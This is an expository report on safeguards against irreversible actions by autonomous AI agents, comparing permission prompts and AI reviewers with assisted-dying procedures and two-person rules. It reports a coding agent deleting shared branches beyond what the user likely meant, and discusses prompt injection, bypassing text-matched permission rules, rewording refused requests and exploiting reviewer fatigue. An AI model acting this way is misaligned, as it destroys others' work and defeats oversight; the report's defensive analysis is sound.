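# Procedural safeguards for irreversible actions by autonomous agents

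## What counts as irreversible, and the four safeguards

An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as running commands or sending messages, without a person directing each step. People can undo most of what agents do, but nobody can recover a deleted archive that had no copy or make a published password secret again. Procedural safeguards are steps meant to prevent wrong actions of this irreversible kind: a delay, a repeated question, a second reviewer or a committee. All four are older than AI. Laws on assisted dying combine several of them, and security organisations have long required two people to act together where one alone could do serious damage. Much of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from these two fields.

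Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour that illustrates most of the ideas in this section. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues build on them. The agent listed the shared branches, wrote a text pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

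Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is private. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it has not seen this in practice. The branch deletion looks like a case of overeagerness or misjudgment.

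### Restoring, compensating, and neither

Anthropic describes the deletion as irreversible, but whether it was depends on facts that can't be determined from the command. GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, has a button for restoring a deleted branch. According to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*, the button works only for the branch behind a closed pull request (a proposal, since settled, to merge the branch's work into the project). If the branch was never in a pull request, recovery may depend on whether a colleague still has a copy.

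In the rest of this report, an action is irreversible if the people responsible cannot restore the state that existed before it, even if they can compensate for some of the harm. The classical definition in AI planning, which *POLAR* (2026) cites, counts more actions as reversible because it requires only that some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. It does not specify who must be able to carry out that sequence or what resources they may use.

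*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a finer division, with four categories of action. Some actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Some have an exact inverse, as when deleting a file undoes creating it. Others have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. For the rest, such as settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup, compensation is impossible or costs too much. The scheme derives from 1987 database research on "sagas", long transactions in which each step is paired with another that compensates for it if the whole transaction fails.

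The line between compensable and irreversible actions is less firm than this sounds. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. A correction may well repair most of the harm, but the customer has still read the first message, so the email is irreversible by the definition above. Anthropic's study, which used Claude to classify actions, found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled agent actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A stricter or looser view of email would change that figure. In practice, an undo button that covers most steps of a task may also lead users to believe that it covers all of them, a risk that *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls the "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

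*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most useful test and builds a five-level scale on it. The earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, the party that acted already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The deleted branches might fail on the first count if no copy survives, or on the second if only an administrator can reach the copy. A leaked password fails on the third, however good the backups are. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users that they cannot remove the data from other people's copies of a project. The first step it gives is compensation, which here means revoking or replacing the password so that the old one no longer opens anything. A colleague's outdated copy may rescue a deleted branch, but such a copy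 can also bring back a leaked secret after everyone else has cleaned up.

Even when everything needed for an undo exists, using it can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved version of a file erased what a colleague had written since the save. A documented undo in Git, the program that manages branches, restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

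A task can also become irreversible partway through. To purge a secret under GitHub's instructions, the user first rewrites the project's history in a private copy and counts the pull requests the rewrite will disrupt. The user can still discard the copy without harm at that point, but the next step, a forced upload to the server, is irreversible. A check belongs just before such a step, when the consequences are visible and can still be avoided.

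### How a permission system decides

Software makes that kind of placement possible because a language model cannot act by itself. It produces a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program controls whether the tool runs. Anthropic's documentation explains that in Claude Code, this program enforces the permission rules. Written instructions to the model influence what it attempts but not what the program allows.

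A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule refers it to a person, and an allow rule lets it through. The program checks them in that order and the first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the full sequence starts with any custom checks the operator has written, followed by the deny rules, the ask rules, a general setting called the permission mode (one mode approves file edits in the project folder, for instance), and the allow rules. If none of these settles the request, it goes to a person or to a function the developer has supplied.

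In the branch case, the agent can list the branches without approval because listing only reads data. The deletion matches no allow rule, so in the ordinary manual mode it triggers a permission prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action. The prompt shows the command and a short description. The user can approve once, refuse, or in many cases approve and opt out of prompts for similar commands. This last option saves an allow rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, so one hurried answer can authorize many later actions.

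Rules of this kind match the text of a command, which is a poor guide to its effects. Git deletes a branch on a server through its "push" command, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" blocks the usual form of the deletion. It doesn't block the same command with an option between "git" and "push". Anthropic's documentation warns that such rules are not a security boundary.

One response is to have an AI model interpret the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place when simpler rules have not already settled them. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code, combines fixed labels with an AI judge. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or sometimes irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible and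 needs the user's approval, while scrolling is labelled never irreversible and runs at once. Clicking a button can open a menu or place an order, so an AI judge decides whether to ask the user.

### Four safeguards and the errors they aim at

A permission prompt is only one of the available procedures, and each suits a different kind of error. Spain's euthanasia law is a useful example because it contains all of them. The text in Spain's official gazette, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 3/2021, de 24 de marzo, de regulación de la eutanasia* (2021), sets out the steps in order.

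**A waiting period** is a required delay between a decision or request and the act. It guards against decisions made in a passing state of mind or without enough information. In Spain, a person seeking assisted dying must make two written requests at least fifteen days apart, and may withdraw or postpone the request at any time. After the first request, the doctor must discuss the diagnosis, possible treatments and palliative care with the patient. If the patient is about to lose the capacity to consent, the doctor may shorten the period and must record why.

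The agent equivalent is delayed execution. The server could hide the branches immediately and erase them a week later. Only half of the original rationale carries over, because a week's pause is unlikely to change what a model would propose from the same text. The delay helps only if somebody reviews the deletion during that week or new information arrives, such as a complaint from the colleague whose branch has vanished.

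**A repeated confirmation** asks the same person again, shortly before the act. It is meant to catch slips, such as a wrong name, a misheard instruction or a key pressed from habit. The Spanish doctor must ask, 24 hours after the second round of discussion ends, whether the patient wishes to continue. The second written request also serves as a confirmation, so the two safeguards overlap. For agents, the equivalent is the permission prompt, which also shows the user how the agent interpreted the request. A user who meant the local branches may notice that the command names the shared server. But a user who wrongly believes that nobody needs the shared branches will say yes again.

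The safeguard against that error, a misjudgement by one party, is **an independent second reviewer**. Spain requires a consulting doctor who is trained in the patient's condition and is not on the first doctor's team. This doctor studies the record, examines the patient and reports on whether the legal conditions are met. The military and security version is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in an act. *Two-person control*, in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, also requires each person to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures. Two-person rules guard against deliberate abuse as well. The American catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, presents dual authorisation as a protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that pairs do not collude. For an agent, the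 second reviewer can be a colleague of the user or an automatic reviewer.

**A committee** checks the case against the rules to catch breaches that the people close to the case have overlooked or agreed to ignore. It can do this before the act, which then needs its permission (prior approval), or afterwards (retrospective review). Spain uses both for euthanasia. A doctor and a lawyer from a regional commission check each case beforehand and have seven days to report. If they disagree, the full commission decides. After the death, the patient's doctor sends in a report, and the commission has two months to verify that everyone followed the procedure, normally from a document without names.

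Agents rarely face an actual committee. The closest equivalent to its prior approval is a rule that an organisation sets for its users. Anthropic's system lets organisations require approval for every call to certain connected tools, whatever the user's own settings allow. Retrospective review takes the form of log audits, in which people or programs search the record of past actions for those that should not have happened. Anthropic built part of its test set for the automatic reviewer from actions that somebody had flagged afterwards. An audit cannot restore a deleted branch, but it can help improve the rules for later cases, and people may take more care when they expect someone to check.

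### Miss rate, false-block rate, independence

Two numbers describe how well each check performs. The miss rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the check lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of proper actions that it stops. Software papers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Neither means much alone, since a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

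The two rates also have different denominators, which matters when wrong actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are wrong, and a reviewer has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. The reviewer blocks nine of the ten wrong actions and about a hundred proper ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes, even though both rates seem low.

When there are several checks, their independence also matters. A check is independent if the second checker makes it without knowing the first checker's answer, and primed if the first checker has already shared information or an answer. A checker from another team can still be primed. Spain's consulting doctor, for example, is an outsider, but the check is primed because the law gives that doctor the existing medical record and the task of corroborating that the conditions hold. Anthropic went further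 with its automatic reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. But this also means the reviewer cannot always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent names a particular job to cancel, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

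Hiding the first answer does not make the checks fully independent. The agent and the reviewer both read the instruction "clean up old branches", and both may interpret it too broadly. This tendency of several checks to miss the same cases is called correlated failure.

### How far the three fields compare

Assisted-dying law, two-person rules and agent permissions all deal with acts that nobody can undo after a certain point, so a procedure has to stop wrong acts before then. Every procedure that does so also delays or blocks some proper acts. The fields otherwise differ in ways that limit what one can borrow from another.

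The largest difference is in who asks for the action and who bears the result. In assisted dying, the person who dies is also the one who asks, except where an earlier written directive speaks for a patient who can no longer decide. Waiting and confirmation therefore test whether that person's wish is informed and stable. An agent acts for others. Its user may have a settled wish for tidy branches, but deleting them may destroy the work of a colleague whom nobody consulted. The question is then what the user authorised and whether they had the right to authorise it. Two-person rules differ from both cases because they assume two insiders who can watch each other, and treat either as a possible source of the danger.

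Agents differ from both in the speed and number of their requests. Anthropic's usage study found that a typical stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the two Spanish requests are fifteen days apart. A Spanish doctor handles each request as a separate case over weeks, but an agent's user may face dozens of prompts in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and users approve the great majority. Anthropic notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. So a finding that people reconsider during a two-week wait is weak evidence of how they will treat a prompt they answer in two seconds.

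The effects of a mistaken block also differ. Delay can prolong a patient's suffering or leave them unable to consent. A blocked agent can often try a safer route that takes more time, although the American security catalogue cautions against dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response.

Finally, the fields differ in what people can measure. Colleagues tend to notice a wrongly deleted branch when they look for it, and researchers can stage thousands of dangerous actions and count how many a reviewer lets through. In assisted dying, nobody can ask the person afterwards whether the decision was right, so records can show withdrawn requests and broken rules, but seldom how often the safeguards missed a wrong decision.

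## What theory predicts about adding checks

Having more reviewers check each action before it is taken can stop more wrong actions. How much this helps depends on how often each reviewer errs and how often they all err on the same action. A short calculation can combine these two rates. It also gives the number of proper actions each added check would block, since a reviewer with the power to stop a wrong action can also stop a proper one.

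### A chain in which everyone must approve

Suppose an action runs only if all n reviewers approve it. Each reviewer has a miss rate p and a false-block rate q, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. A wrong action runs only if every reviewer misses it, which has probability pⁿ. All n reviewers approve a proper action with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one blocks it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

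If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong actions and blocks 2% of proper ones, a chain of three misses 0.2³, or 0.8%, of wrong actions and blocks 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of proper ones. Compared with a single reviewer, the chain cuts misses to a twenty-fifth and roughly triples false blocks. This tradeoff looks less favorable in absolute numbers when wrong actions are rare, as with the agent that takes ten in 10,000. A single reviewer lets two of the ten through and blocks about 200 proper actions. The chain of three lets through 0.08 on average and blocks nearly 600.

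### Misses that reviewers share

Independence does most of the work in that result. Suppose instead that a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that misleads all of them at once, such as a description that names the wrong server. The 20% miss rate then splits into 2% common to everyone and 18% peculiar to each reviewer. Three reviewers fail together either through the common cause or through three separate mistakes, so their joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.18³, or about 2.6%. This is more than three times the independent figure. (The sum counts a few cases twice, but the error is only about a hundredth of a percentage point.)

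| Reviewers who must all approve | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if a tenth are common to all | False blocks if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 9.6% |

When some misses have a common cause, the miss rate cannot fall below 2% however many reviewers are added, while false blocks keep rising. For the agent with ten wrong actions in 10,000, adding a second reviewer causes about 130 more false blocks for each additional wrong action stopped. The third reviewer adds about 720 for each, and the fourth about 3,900. False blocks can have common causes too, which slightly reduces their number. If a tenth of them do, three reviewers block 5.5% of proper actions instead of 5.9%.

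Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model and use it for backup equipment such as pumps and generators. A handbook of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, writes a component's total failure probability Q as (1 − β)Q + βQ. The second part is the share of failures that strike the whole group at once, so β is 0.1 in the example above. The model ignores causes that strike some components and spare others. The regulator's own models use alpha factors instead, because engineers can calculate these directly from records of past failures. Here α₁ is the share of failure events that hit exactly one component, α₂ the share that hit exactly two, and so on. For three components of which one is enough, the probability that all fail is

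(α₁Q)³ + 3/2 (α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

If a tenth of miss events mislead exactly two reviewers and another tenth mislead all three, this comes to 2.9%. Nearly all the risk comes from the last term, the causes that mislead all three, while those that mislead only two add little.

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) gives one tenth as a typical β for hardware and concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. β may be higher for reviewers. If half of their misses have a common cause, three reviewers let through 10.1% of wrong actions, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 10%.

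Engineers reduce β by using components that differ in design, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings, but components that differ in one respect may still be alike in another. According to the NRC handbook, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998. The pumps had different drivers but similar seals. Two AI reviewers from different companies can likewise fail together if both rely on the same misleading description of an action.

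A second check can still be worthwhile. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, objected to several articles that had used common causes to dismiss redundancy altogether. They showed that its value depends on how prevalent such causes are, how many units already exist and what another one costs. The table supports this. Even when a tenth of misses are shared, the second reviewer removes almost three quarters of all misses, while the fourth and fifth reviewers are hard to justify.

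### A second hurdle or a second chance

Whether stopping one wrong action justifies 130 false blocks depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied this tradeoff in firms that choose among investment projects, comparing two ways of arranging two fallible managers. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from both. In a polyarchy, either can approve alone, so a project that one rejects gets a second chance with the other. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and the polyarchy rejects fewer good ones, so neither is better in general.

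Their condition carries over directly to agents. Let a be the share of proposed actions that are proper, G the gain from a proper one and L the loss from a wrong one. A second hurdle pays when

(1 − a) × L × p(1 − p) > a × G × q(1 − q).

Here p(1 − p) is the extra share of wrong actions that the second reviewer stops, and q(1 − q) is the extra share of proper ones. Sah and Stiglitz also explain this without algebra, by considering an action on which the two reviewers disagree. If the sensible decision is then to stop, the second approval is worth requiring. Otherwise it has no value, because one approval was enough.

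With one wrong action in a thousand and the error rates used above, the condition holds when a wrong action does more than about 122 times as much harm as a proper one does good. Deleting the only copy of a year's records may well meet that condition, but renaming a file won't. So the theory predicts that a second reviewer improves results for a narrow class of actions and worsens them for the rest. The threshold is probably somewhat lower for agents than for firms, because Sah and Stiglitz treat a rejected good project as lost, whereas an agent whose proper action is blocked can often achieve the same goal another way.

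That flexibility can also weaken review. An agent that can reword a refused request and resubmit it turns a single reviewer into a polyarchy. If each attempt were independent, a reviewer with a 20% miss rate would pass 36% of wrong actions within two attempts and 67% within five. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, so these figures are probably too high, but repeated attempts clearly let more wrong actions through. The same thing happens when a second reviewer sees only the actions that the first one blocked. False blocks fall to 0.04%, but the miss rate rises to 36%. An organisation that adds this kind of appeal stage may believe it has added a safeguard, but it has given wrong actions a second chance of approval.

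Committees lie between the two arrangements. If three reviewers vote and two approvals are enough, the miss rate is 10.4% and the false-block rate is about 0.1%. Both are lower than for one reviewer, which is impossible in a chain where every reviewer has a veto. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives the best number of approvals for a committee of any size. With these error rates and one wrong action in a thousand, requiring two approvals out of three is best when a wrong action does between about 3 and 600 times as much harm as a proper one does good. Unanimity is best only above that range. The general rule, put more simply in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991), is to require the smallest number of approvals at which an action with that many approvals is worth taking on average.

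More elaborate structures do better still. If an action needs approval from all three reviewers in either of two separate chains, the miss rate is 1.6% and the false-block rate 0.35%. Sah and Stiglitz show that stacking such structures drives both kinds of error towards zero, so that in their model only the cost of reviewing prevents perfect decisions. That conclusion requires errors to be independent. Extra layers don't stop a description that fools every reviewer, so the 2% floor from the common cause remains. Sah adds that people garble what they pass on and can contaminate one another's judgement, so an organisation would not be infallible even if reviewing cost nothing.

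### Reviewers who know about each other

Unlike a pump, a human reviewer can know that there is a backup, and it is sensible to adjust somewhat for this. As Sah notes, a manager whose approval is final should typically demand more of a project than one whose approval leads to another check. Problems arise when each reviewer relaxes further than the others expect.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument, which has three parts.

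Adding components makes a system more complex. They can interact in ways nobody planned, and a backup can itself bring down the system. Sagan gives the example of engines on an airliner. An extra engine helps if the others stop, but it may also catch fire. He assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine fails on 1% of flights (a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic), an aircraft that can fly on one engine crashes on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three, so two engines are safest. Sagan says Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

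The analogy with guards is weaker for a chain of approvals. An extra guard may let attackers in, but an extra reviewer cannot carry out the action alone, and at worst approves something the other reviewers would have had to judge anyway. An extra reviewer adds a similar risk if reviewing requires access, because anyone who must read a secret before approving its use could leak it.

Sagan's second point is shirking, which psychologists study as social loafing. Guards who believe that others will respond may pay less attention themselves. He illustrated this with a model in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, the force is 84% effective with two guards, 56% with five and 0% with six.

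Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, published alongside the article, that these figures depend entirely on the assumed curve. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85, effectiveness climbs to about 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn considered the multiplying version more realistic, since managers of guarded sites employ large forces and evidently do not find that each guard becomes useless. He also thought each guard might be more effective in a larger force, because a handful of guards who expect to lose may run away, and only a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule. No public data could settle the shape of the curve, so he proposed measuring it in mock attacks.

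Under the chain formula, two independent reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer who misses 20% of wrong actions only if each of the two misses more than about 45%, because 0.45² is about 0.2. Knowing about the other reviewer would therefore have to make each person shirk enough to more than double their miss rate. That is a large effect but a possible one, and trials are needed to show whether real pairs come near it. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model that builds on Sagan, shows at least that adding people can backfire when each team member has to make the effort to be watchful but shares the benefit with the others.

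The third part of the argument is that people who trust a backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Sagan reads the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example. Each joint at issue in the booster rocket had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, at first supported a postponement because of the cold. All four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold stiffened both seals, so the backup failed from the same cause as the first. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch, or by a culture that had come to accept known risks, and it is hard to judge between these explanations from the record of one night.

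Three reviewers who share a tenth of their misses let through 2.6% of wrong actions, compared with 20% for one reviewer. Trusting the reviewers could make users bolder, but their agents would have to propose almost eight times as many wrong actions to cancel the benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a growing guard force and found, compatibly, that overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, though it left the system more exposed to a common-mode failure. Infiltration was the most damaging mechanism. The managers' ability to supervise guards stayed fixed while the force grew, so each wave of hiring let in more infiltrators, security fell, and the managers responded by hiring again. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse.

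Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, though Sagan never claimed that it usually backfires. Yellman separated two kinds of linked failure. In a cascading failure, one component damages the next, as when an engine fire spreads. In the other kind, an outside cause affects several components at once, as the cold affected the seals. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Keeping reviewers from seeing each other's answers prevents a cascade, in which one person's mistaken approval persuades the next, but it doesn't protect against a false statement that all of them read.

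A chain of reviewers that blocks 5.9% of proper actions also gives people a daily reason to bypass it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observes that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that keep them from working, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. If people route one in twenty actions past the reviewers, and wrong actions are as common among those as elsewhere, the overall miss rate rises from 2.6% to 7.5%. That is worse than removing the third reviewer, since two reviewers without a bypass miss 5.2% of wrong actions.

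### A reviewer who tires

The chain formula also assumes that a reviewer is as good on the three-hundredth request as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. In the simulation, an automatic guard gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the guard refers the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions but also more of the harmless ones, and each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

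Turan models the reviewer's reliability r after ℓ requests as

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% after 50 requests and reaches the floor after 65. Turan ran the model on 125 actions and, for each capacity, looked for the referral rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

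| Requests handled before tiring | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, referring all actions is worse than referring about two thirds of them. This result depends on reviewer fatigue. Turan treated letting through one of the worst actions as fifty times as bad as a needless referral, and the best policy was to refer almost everything when the reviewer never tired.

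Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says that the main result follows from it. Other modeling choices favor the same result. The model has no breaks, and when the guard refers all 125 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 spends nearly half the session at the floor. Turan also labels 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, whereas in ordinary use nearly all are harmless. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict what would happen in a real workplace. The model supports only the claim that if attention declines fast enough, there is a point beyond which more permission prompts let more dangerous actions through. Experiments are needed to determine whether working reviewers ever reach that point.

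In the same model, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless ones are enough to give the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. A guard that refers only 26% keeps the reviewer from tiring until the attacker sends about 100 harmless actions, after which its protection fails too.

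Turan's other finding affects all the arithmetic so far, because a miss rate is meaningful only if people agree on which actions are wrong. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement among the roles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious role only 45. The model was only imitating reviewers, so the agreement figure is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that some apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as a risk.

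### What a delay is worth

A waiting period can catch errors that every reviewer would share, because it leaves time for new facts to arrive, whereas adding reviewers only adds judgements of the same facts. Two economics papers from 1974 gave the first exact account of what waiting for new facts is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Someone who preserves the land can still develop it later, but someone who develops it cannot undo that after learning that it was worth more untouched. Arrow and Fisher showed that the value of this lost choice counts against developing now, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* similarly showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will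 choose the irreversible option too often.

A simple version takes a few lines. An action is wrong with probability w. A proper action gains G and a wrong one loses L, so acting at once is worth (1 − w)G − wL on average. Waiting costs c, and during the wait somebody discovers a wrong action with probability s and cancels it. Waiting and then acting is worth (1 − w)G − w(1 − s)L − c. The difference between the two is wsL − c, so delay pays when

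w × s × L > c.

The product ws is the chance that new information reverses the decision. A delay is worthwhile only if this chance, multiplied by the loss that a reversal avoids, exceeds the loss the delay causes.

People most easily overlook s, the chance of a reversal. If a server hides deleted branches for a week but tells nobody, s is close to zero. Messaging everyone who has used the branches raises s with little effort. A delay also achieves nothing if information arrives but nobody has the authority to cancel the action.

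By the same formula, an extra day of waiting is worthwhile only while the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the loss from the delay. Suppose 1% of branch deletions are wrong, each wrong deletion wastes 40 hours of colleagues' work, and the owner of a wrongly hidden branch notices at a steady rate of 0.5 a day, or after two days on average. Waiting then initially prevents losses at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 40, or 0.2 hours a day, and this benefit shrinks as more owners notice. If each day of delay wastes 0.02 hours, the best waiting period is about four and a half days. If it wastes 0.2 hours or more, the deletion should happen at once. A single waiting period for all irreversible actions will therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

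Waiting can also close off options, so delay is not necessarily the cautious choice. A company that waits a week before it revokes a leaked password gives an intruder a week to use it. In assisted dying, a patient may lose the capacity to decide during the wait, which is why the Spanish law allows a doctor to shorten it. In the formula, c rises steeply as that loss of capacity approaches. The formula shows which values someone would need to set a waiting period, but it cannot supply them. For assisted dying, people disagree even about what counts as a loss.

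### Rules beforehand and sanctions afterwards

Waiting periods, confirmations and second reviewers all apply before an action. The alternative is to let people act and hold them responsible if something goes wrong. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), using four considerations.

Two considerations favour sanctions after harm occurs. The people who carry out an activity often know its risks and benefits better than a regulator does, so the threat of liability lets them choose precautions that suit their case. Sanctions are also cheaper to run, because courts handle only cases where harm occurred, while a rule applies to everyone. The other two considerations favour rules set beforehand. A person who cannot pay for the whole harm has too little reason to prevent it, as does a person who will probably escape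 a claim, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to its source.

Suppose a precaution would remove a 1% chance of destroying data worth $100,000. It is worth taking at any cost up to $1,000. But if victims trace the damage to its cause only half the time, and the person responsible owns $40,000, that person's expected liability without the precaution is only 0.01 × 0.5 × $40,000, or $200. The person therefore has no financial reason to take a precaution that costs between $200 and $1,000, even though it would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Raising the penalty does not help, because the person cannot pay more than $40,000. This is the strongest theoretical reason to require prior approval for irreversible actions, where the loss may exceed what anyone can pay or may be impossible to repair with money.

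A retrospective review can protect only later cases, through deterrence or learning. Deterrence works when people who are about to act expect a review and a penalty, and care about the penalty. Past reviews make that expectation credible. A coding agent cannot be fined, so the penalty has to deter the company that built it or the person who gave it access, and the agent may act when neither is watching.

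Learning from an audit depends less on the motives of whoever acted. If an audit uncovers a flaw that would cause a wrong action with probability f in each of M later cases, and each wrong action causes a loss L, fixing the flaw prevents an expected loss of f × M × L. M is large for an agent that runs the same kind of command thousands of times, so discovering a single mistake can justify a great deal of auditing. When an organisation takes a decision only once in a decade, M is close to zero, and a review afterwards cannot replace a check beforehand.

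Both routes depend on finding the wrong actions. If ten of 10,000 actions are wrong, an auditor who examines a random 1% has less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten, and anyone considering a risky action faces a 1% chance of detection. Complaints or automatic flags that point the auditor to suspicious actions can improve these odds considerably. Shavell concluded that a full solution would use rules and liability together, in proportions that depend on the activity. For agents, this suggests prior approval for the few actions whose harm nobody could remedy, and later review for the many that are sure to recur and whose harm is easy to remedy.

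## Experiments on asking people to confirm

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer's attention runs out. Computer security researchers began measuring this long before people had to approve AI agents' actions, because consent dialogs, browser warnings and app permissions raise the same problem. A program stops, describes something that may be risky and waits for an answer, and people get used to answering yes.

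### Habituation to dialogs and warnings

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variants of one consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a variant looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and use of the online help to judge whether people had thought about their answer. They suspected that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught users to accept any dialog that looked like one.

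Android used to list an app's permissions before installation so that users could cancel if the app requested too much access. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched others install apps in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*, 2012). Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions, and 42% did not know that they existed.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, sets in fast. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance each time held attention better. The results suggest that part of the decline happens without any decision to stop reading, though brain scans don't show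 what people would have clicked.

Field data are more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about the most common certificate error, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this difference as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also pointed out that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked before. Since many certificate warnings are false alarms, clicking through one is often the right decision.

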